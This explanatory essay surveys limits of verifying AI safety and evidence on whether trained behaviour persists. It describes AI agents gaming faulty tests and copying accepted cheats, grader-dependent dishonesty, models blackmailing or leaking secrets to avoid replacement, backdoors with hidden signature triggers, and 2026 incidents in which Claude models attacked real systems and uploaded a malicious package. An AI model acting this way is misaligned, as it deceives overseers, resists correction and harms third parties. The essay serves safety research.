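In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program D could do this. We could then write a program G that takes any program's code and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code. G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own code, D's output is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

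Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. A program that runs a puzzle solver and then opens the safe breaks the rule only if the puzzle solver finishes. Any program could take the puzzle solver's place, so a checker that applied the rule correctly to every program could also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

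The same trick works for other properties. If a program q differs in some property from a program that never does anything visible, we can write a third program that silently runs the puzzle solver and then behaves like q. Whether this third program has the property depends on whether the puzzle solver finishes.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a gatekeeper that decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and run it for as long as it likes, but it needs finite evidence that a machine can check for every verdict. The results for three rules are:

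| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every safe program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program ever opens the safe, anyone who watches it for long enough will see it happen. But a program that has left the safe closed for a million steps could still open it on the next one. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program will keep the safe closed forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians haven't proved or disproved.

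Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook can't approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the rulebook never approves it, and the program searches forever without opening the safe.

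A time limit makes every question about a program's behaviour answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole period in a sealed environment. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, since a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, and only the one that ran each program for the full time was right.

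A neural network that does a fixed amount of calculation for each output always stops, so undecidability does not prevent checking a single output. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. Rice's theorem matters more for AI agents that write programs or run without a limit on time and memory.

### Accepting only programs that come with a proof

The gatekeeper can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, so it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Operating systems already screen programs this way with eBPF, a technology for running small extension programs inside the system's core. Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with its own proof.

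Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to approve. It then needs a set A that it can check and that satisfies

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

For the three rules above, no checkable A equals P, but a smaller checkable A can still contain everything in O. For example, a gatekeeper could approve only programs with no instruction for opening the safe.

The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on simple machines small enough to classify exactly. A check that looked only for the forbidden instruction approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but 47.3% of those with five. An equally crude check for leaked secrets approved 35.3% and 10.9%, respectively. More careful methods did better on 483,641 very short programs. They made no mistakes and certified 98.2% for the safe-opening rule and 42.6% of those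 with a known answer for the secrecy rule.

Ordinary programs are rarely as hard to check as the ones in the proofs. Running each of 2.2 million random programs for 128 steps caught every one that opened the safe, excluding the few whose status was unclear. An AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper wouldn't write random programs, but a gatekeeper that requires a proof would reject any program it couldn't prove safe, including the AI system's tricks.

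Rejecting a safe program doesn't have to reduce performance, because there may be an equivalent program that passes. Someone could add a guard to the Goldbach program that blocks any attempt to open the safe. The guarded program is provably safe, and if the original was safe, the two behave identically. The same guard works on any program, so Hubinger's conversion is possible for this rule with almost no overhead, despite Rice's theorem.

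The guard works because a machine can detect the forbidden act before it happens and blocking the act does no harm. The guard can't enforce rules that lack an exact specification or a safe default action. The closest equivalent for a network's own answers is certified training, which has greatly reduced accuracy.

### Do safe models have measure zero?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that machine learning cannot produce a perfectly safe AI system. The argument begins with a supposed paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for a task, but to teach a model every safety rule, they would need examples that cover all of those rules. Examples alone do leave gaps, but developers can state some rules exactly, such as a speed limit, and enforce them without examples.

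Yao then presents several theorems. One is that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, which means they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area. If this were true, a network with random weights would have zero chance of being safe.

In the proof, each setting of the weights has a safety margin and counts as safe if that margin is at least ε. Yao argues that a tiny change in the weights can always push the margin below ε. But Yao also states that the margin changes continuously with the weights. So if a network's margin is above ε, every network with sufficiently similar weights is also safe, and together these networks take up some volume in the space of possible weights.

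The taxi's network shows this. Its simplest version calculates x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.35 and keeps the taxi stopped if the result is positive. If each of the three numbers 1, −2 and 0.35 changes by up to 0.05, the result over the whole range of readings is still at least

0.95 × 0.4 − 2.05 × 0.3 + 0.30 = 0.065.

Every network in this small box of settings therefore keeps the taxi stopped.

Yao's own simulation also conflicts with the theorem. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) were below the chosen hazard threshold. If such policies had measure zero, the simulation would almost certainly have found none. Yao claims that the result for perfect safety carries over to policies with some tolerated error, but the proof of this assumes that a looser tolerance admits no more policies than a stricter one, when the reverse is true.

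Even if safe settings did have measure zero, training doesn't choose settings at random. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 3)². A random number has zero chance of being exactly 3, but gradient descent with a step size of ¼ halves the distance to 3 at every step. After 20 steps, w is about a million times closer to 3 than it was at the start.

Yao tries to rule this out with another theorem, which concludes that almost no training path ever reaches a safe setting. But the proof assumes its key points as axioms, namely that the safe set is extremely thin and that training paths avoid thin sets. An arbitrary curve on a page will usually miss a given point, but gradient descent follows a path towards low loss. The geometry doesn't settle the main question, which is whether low loss also means safe behaviour.

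Another problem with the argument is that it would also rule out finding capable models through training. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for giving a yes-or-no output, and Yao supposes that only one of them is perfectly safe. The one rule that solves a particular task perfectly is just as rare, but training often finds rules that solve tasks well. Rarity alone therefore can't show that training will fail to find safe models.

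### Is checking safety too hard?

Yao's other main theorem is that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has short evidence. Checking safety is in coNP because one harmful output proves that a policy is unsafe. A coNP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP.

To prove the second part, Yao starts with a logical formula that has m yes-or-no variables and constructs a policy that behaves safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The policy is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. A checker that was fast for every policy could also quickly identify formulas that are always true. This would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe P = NP is false.

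This theorem is sound. Unless P = NP, it rules out a fast and exact method that works on whatever model training produces. But it covers all policies, including ones that encode very hard logical formulas, so it doesn't imply that every policy is hard to check. A developer can train a model that is easy to verify or build a limiter whose safety is obvious.

The theorem also applies only when the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. With m = 100 yes-or-no inputs, this is less than one failure in 10³⁰. Yao argues that an error rate of one in a billion, which society might demand of powerful AI, is also too hard to verify. But about three billion random tests without a failure would establish that rate with 95% confidence for the tested distribution, however large m is.

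Some other hardness results are more specific about how long a check must take, and many of these relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions, and ETH was the conjecture that any method for solving it must take time exponential in n in the worst case. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026.

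Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI's method runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) time, according to Aaronson (2026). Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, because of the refutation, every lower bound based on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) rests on a false assumption. A proof that relied on ETH to show that some safety check must take exponential time therefore no longer supports that conclusion, although the conclusion might still be true.

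The proof of coNP-completeness doesn't use ETH, so Yao's theorem stands. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the refutation doesn't establish that P = NP. It also won't speed up verification in practice. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

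### Must flexible networks be dangerous?

A universal approximator is a type of network that can match any continuous function as closely as desired if it is large enough. Most common network designs qualify. In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) argues that any useful network of this kind must be full of "catastrophes", points where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in behaviour.

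Yao concludes that these networks must have catastrophes because they can compute functions that do. Almost all functions are full of catastrophes, Yao reasons, so a large network chosen at random will probably compute one of them. But training doesn't choose networks at random, and even very large networks can be free of catastrophes. For example, if a developer sets all the weights in a network's last layer to zero, it gives the same output for every input. Such a network is useless, but it shows that size and flexibility don't make catastrophes inevitable, so Yao would have to show that useful behaviour makes them inevitable.

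Yao tries to measure how much of the input space is catastrophic for the most common networks, which divide the possible inputs into regions and calculate a different linear function in each. Yao treats every point near a boundary between regions as catastrophic. By this measure, over 40% of a two-dimensional input space is catastrophic for a network with just 100 neurons.

However, the output is continuous at these boundaries, and only its slope changes. For example, max(0, x) has a boundary at zero, but moving x from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the output by only 0.01. Yao's formula also gives a maximum safe size of about 0.00003 neurons, so even a single-neuron network would count as unsafe.

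Yao's best evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. They show that ordinary training leaves networks fragile. Certified training provably removes this fragility around many images, so it is not inevitable everywhere. But certified training also reduces accuracy, and that loss is better evidence of a conflict between performance and safety than Yao's formula is.

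Yao concludes from the theorem that no AI system can verify another, that complete interpretability is self-defeating, and that any AI able to solve the alignment problem must itself be unaligned. In each proof, Yao argues that the task requires a universal approximator, that every universal approximator has catastrophic failures, and that nobody can therefore rely on the result.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a simple program can check the work of an unreliable system. In the refutation of ETH, for example, a Claude model found Anthropic's algorithm, but the proof is written in Lean, so people can trust the result without trusting Claude.

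Yao accepts that training favours stable behaviour on the training data but argues that this guarantees nothing about other inputs. This is correct, but it describes the familiar problem of distribution shift and does not prove that no method can overcome it.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden way to make a model misbehave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly make the model approve any application with a slight change, such as a different last digit in the amount requested. It could then sell instructions for making that change.

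One of their methods can add a backdoor to any model. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Someone without the key who can only run the two models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. Inspecting the model's code could still reveal the signature check.

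A second method plants a backdoor in models that use random Fourier features, a technique in which training starts by drawing a large set of random numbers. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data but chooses numbers with a hidden pattern. Even someone with the finished model, the training data and those numbers can't efficiently detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for simple networks with one hidden layer.

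These theorems depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. The first assumes that nobody can forge certain digital signatures. The second assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The version for simple networks assumes that it is hard to find a hidden pattern in random data. These assumptions rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, so the slower algorithm that refuted ETH doesn't contradict them.

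If the assumptions hold, no efficient test can detect every backdoor in models from an untrusted source. This is a serious problem for certifying robustness, because a model that an attacker can fool on every input may look exactly like a perfectly robust one. But the recipient can still demand a proof of robustness. If a training procedure normally returns a robust model with a proof that is quick to check, a backdoored model will be detectable because it can't have a valid proof. Procedures that allow undetectable backdoors therefore can't also provide such proofs.

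A developer who controls the training has further options. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together, and that in either case the company prove it ran the training correctly. They also consider retraining the finished model for a few steps, but their signature-based backdoors can survive. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes can be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

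### Could ordinary training produce such a backdoor?

An honest developer who draws random numbers fairly would almost never get the hidden pattern by chance. The remaining worry is that a model might learn a cryptographic trigger from its training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this cannot happen by one common route.

In this route, an attacker adds training examples labelled according to a secret rule, so that the model misbehaves on inputs that satisfy the rule and behaves normally on all others. If the attack works with 10,000 labelled examples, the trained model recognises new inputs that satisfy the rule, so the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples from the same distribution could learn it by running the same procedure.

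This kind of attack therefore can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from labelled examples, and a defender with enough examples can reconstruct any rule it does install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender both succeeded as they got more examples when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

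The proof covers reconstructing a backdoor's rule from examples, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a defender will detect or remove the backdoor. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which a developer lacks if nobody knows that a backdoor exists.

It also doesn't cover a model that chooses its own trigger. A deceptive model that can run code could, in principle, wait for a message with a valid signature from an organisation whose public key it knows. Testers couldn't forge the message, for the same reason they can't factor RSA-2048. The rule would have to come from the model's own planning rather than from training labels, and these theorems don't establish whether training produces models that plan this way.

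### Two agents that look the same in training

Training could also select the wrong model without anyone planting anything, because a good and a bad model may behave identically on all the training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for honesty, where the goal is to train an AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe.

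They define a training strategy as an objective that depends only on what the developers can observe, a way of choosing training situations and collecting data, and an algorithm that uses the data to produce a trained agent. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if both perform optimally in all the training situations and it might return either one.

In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI system learns to predict the labels. The system could learn to be an honest agent, which reports whether the code is correct, or what they call an evaluation simulator, which reports what the engineer would think. If the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code, all correctly, both agents score 1,000. After deployment, they disagree about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest agent reports the bug, while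 the evaluation simulator reports that the code is fine.

They prove that an indifferent strategy may return the evaluation simulator even if the feedback during training is perfect, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. The result is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. If the engineer mislabels ten of the 1,000 pieces in a way that the system can learn, the honest agent scores 990 and the simulator still scores 1,000, so every optimal agent is dishonest.

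This theorem applies to models that developers want to train, so they can't escape it by avoiding strange programs. A closely related result in the same paper covers goals other than honesty. If two goals lead to the same best behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour elsewhere, an indifferent strategy may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

But the theorem shows only that the wrong agent is possible, not that it is likely. In real training, gradient descent finds some solutions more easily than others. It might favour honesty if reporting a belief is simpler than predicting an engineer's opinion, or it might favour the simulator, since language models learn a great deal about human opinions from text. A developer would need to know which one it favours, and how strongly, before relying on this bias.

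More information could also break the tie. Developers could use better tools to find the right answers in situations where the original evaluator fails, then train on those situations. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. For code, a team could run a program for months and correct the engineer's labels based on the bugs that appear. The new evidence breaks the tie only in the situations it covers.

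Feedback about a model's internal workings could help distinguish two agents that behave identically, because they may still process information differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest researching this kind of feedback, and their theorem doesn't cover strategies that use it. But the feedback also has to distinguish an honest agent from one that has learned to look honest internally. If both receive the same score, they are tied again, and the lie-detector experiments show that this can happen when the detector misses too many lies.

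Some guarantees don't require breaking the tie. If acceptable behaviour means staying below a speed limit, a proof that covers every input rules out any agent that would exceed it, whatever the agent believes or wants. Honesty is harder to guarantee because the same answer can be honest from one agent and dishonest from another, depending on what each believes.

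## Do models trained to behave acceptably keep doing so?

A model that behaves acceptably when training ends may not keep doing so. Further optimisation can reward it for misbehaving, and people can use it in situations unlike any in its training.

The evidence on current models can be read as showing either that acceptable behaviour is a disposition that carries over to new situations and can be broadened by better training, or that it is a narrow habit that breaks down when misbehaving would help the model succeed at its task.

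### When a higher score makes things worse

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in ways its designers did not intend. In one boat-racing game, a trained agent drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is what the designers want.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy is safe to optimise by any method and to any degree. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

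J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average reward that a policy earns. Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Switching to a policy that scores higher on this proxy gains at least 1 from those two rooms and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the true reward can't fall.

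This protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, so its true reward and proxy reward are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Its true reward is 1.9 but its proxy reward is only 0.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same problem arises in every finite environment when all policies, including random ones, are allowed. A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't avoid the problem. But for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without giving them all the same score.

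Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy is very strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, even though training is unlikely to find that policy. They acknowledge this, and add that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose a robot following the reference policy cleans each of the three rooms half the time, or 1.5 rooms on average. Maximising the attic-only proxy may leave just one room clean, which counts as hacking. Maximising the proxy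 for the attic and bedroom isn't hacking, because it leaves at least two rooms clean.

Reward hacking can also begin suddenly. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues describe, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good behaviour halfway through training is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will behave well. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit the available policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or stop relying on reward maximisation. They suggest alternatives such as constrained learning and quantilizers.

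### Misbehaviour that spreads from reward hacking

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which models rewarded for cheating on some tasks also cheated on unrelated ones, which makes reward hacking harder to contain. In one of these, a 2025 study of Anthropic's production training, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. The training prompt presents the cheat as allowed, so that a model that cheats does not also learn to break rules.

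A visible score can have a similar effect. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, studied agents that can see a measure of their success, such as a balance or a performance dashboard. Reinforcement learning could lead an agent to try to raise the displayed number and neglect its real task in domains outside its training.

OpenAI tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes its grader rewards. It trained the model on invented documents. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its coding task.

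Late in reinforcement learning, the model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second honesty test gave the same result. This is some of the most direct evidence for the habit reading, because the model stayed honest or broke its promise depending on which it expected the grader to reward.

### Cheating among agents

Even without further training, a model's behaviour can change when it sees what other agents have done. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

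Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid found that the gap came from a single sentence that only the teams had received, promising an "accepted" label for any code that passed the tests agents could see. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when they received that sentence, and only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when Vaid removed it.

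From the second round on, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted accepted cheats in the record and varied the number:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

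Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which would explain why identical code spread more when it carried that label. Vaid also suggests that agents may use the record to find methods that work, which would explain why they copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. An agent that treats the label as permission has arguably misunderstood the rule, but that excuse doesn't apply to an agent that copies a rejected cheat.

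The cheating carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also put a single cheater into networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, with no labels. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker causal evidence than the planted records, because Vaid controlled the first cheater but not which neighbours cheated later. The spread also depended on the task, since no agent cheated on a second problem.

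When honest agents posted warnings in the networks, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. Warnings did much less once a cheat had been accepted. In small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if there was no label.

Every agent ran on a released model with fixed weights, so none of this required changing the model. The results for most models favour the habit reading. Claude Opus 5.5 is the exception, since it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and used gpt-5.6-luna for most of the experiments. Vaid also cites a study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

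Cheating has also spread in less controlled settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were supposed to prove mathematical theorems. One found it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

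The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that shared exploits on a message board. It is hard to tell from cases like this how much the agents influenced one another, because they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. In experiments, Vaid avoided this difficulty by choosing which agents would see a planted cheat.

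### Documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to generalise. One approach starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of ordinary text. That text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, so a model might learn to expect AI systems, including itself, to behave that way.

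Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. Each model then had to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

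| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

For each scenario in the middle column, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, so an improvement there is unsurprising. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence of a disposition, because those scenarios came from a textbook for which the researchers had generated no documents. But here too, the model only chose between two written options and did not have to act.

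The effect also persisted after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All the models went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

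A test on a larger model was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

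The three models ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' scenarios, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents usually had similar effects, and both were at least as good as no documents. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model. The models' average scores did not differ significantly in agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks instead of answering a question. These tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

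These results favour the habit reading, at least for this kind of document. However, OpenAI used only about 340 million tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion. OpenAI also did not follow the documents with examples of good behaviour, a step that other researchers have found to matter a great deal.

### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Examples alone can leave the intended lesson unclear, as in the proof that two agents may behave identically throughout training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, a liking for affordable things in one case and for American things in the other. Both copies then trained on identical conversations that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the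 first copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and fashion, and the second favoured pro-American positions on politics.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In their test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this, for example by leaking secrets. They wrote a specification explaining why an AI system shouldn't act this way, trained models on documents about the specification, and then trained them on examples of good behaviour in short conversations.

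Training with the documents reduced misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without them, on examples that included written reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. For the second model, the advantage of the documents disappeared when the researchers used far more examples, but misaligned behaviour was then close to zero with both methods, and a harder test might still show a difference.

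The results favour the disposition reading because the training conversations were very different from the test. However, the specification directly addressed the behaviours the test measured, self-preservation and harming others to protect a goal, so the training and the test differed more in form than in subject.

Some models trained on rules without explanations reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions. Adding the reasons for each rule reduced this kind of reasoning from 20% to 2% in one model, while adding more detailed rules of about the same total length reduced it to 12%.

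In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools.

Researchers first tried training on situations like those in the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI system could reach its goal by unethical means and kept only the responses in which it declined to do so. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they instead used responses that discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

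A later dataset, "difficult advice", was much less like the test. In it, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, but the model takes no actions and faces no dilemma of its own. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. The misalignment rate was about 1% with this rewriting and 19% without it.

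Models trained on the two datasets scored similarly on the test but not on separate audits, which looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve the audit results, whereas training on the advice dataset produced the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios.

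This one study therefore supports both readings of the evidence. Training on the test produced a narrow habit and made the test less useful for detecting a wider problem, while training on advice led to something closer to a disposition. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems also helped. In one experiment they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither was about blackmail.

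### Does good behaviour survive later training?

These gains are of little use if later training removes them. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about the constitution and then applied reinforcement learning. The model kept its advantage over one that had not been trained on the documents. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it was an easy test of whether good behaviour survives training for performance.

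In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to reason about harmful and ordinary requests in the same way, by considering the person's aim, the relevant facts and the likely consequences. This reduced the average success rate of harmful requests by 72% to 81%. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the rate fell from 25.4% to 4.9%.

Zhao and colleagues then continued training on general tasks alone, without safety examples or rewards for safety. The models kept much of their resistance, while comparison models became less safe. This favours the disposition reading, but the tests mostly measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. Ordinary training tasks may give a model little reason to stop refusing, whereas a task it can finish only by cheating directly rewards misbehaviour.

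*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on cheating. The researchers, at OpenAI, mixed a small amount of training for traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training these traits only in conversations about health also improved behaviour in other areas.

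The model was harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, but it still followed prompts asking for helpful behaviour. It also held up better than a comparison model when the researchers trained it to give bad medical advice, but the comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may therefore come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

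### The 2026 incidents

Some evidence comes from real incidents rather than tests designed to measure alignment. During hacking exercises, Claude models attacked real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. In September, after a fuller investigation, the company withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the attacks to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task despite possible harm.

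In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of this incident and edited the evidence it saw. When its surroundings looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that they came from real systems. This suggests the model could interpret the evidence correctly but failed to do so while pursuing the task.

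Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its restraint may have been due to chance.

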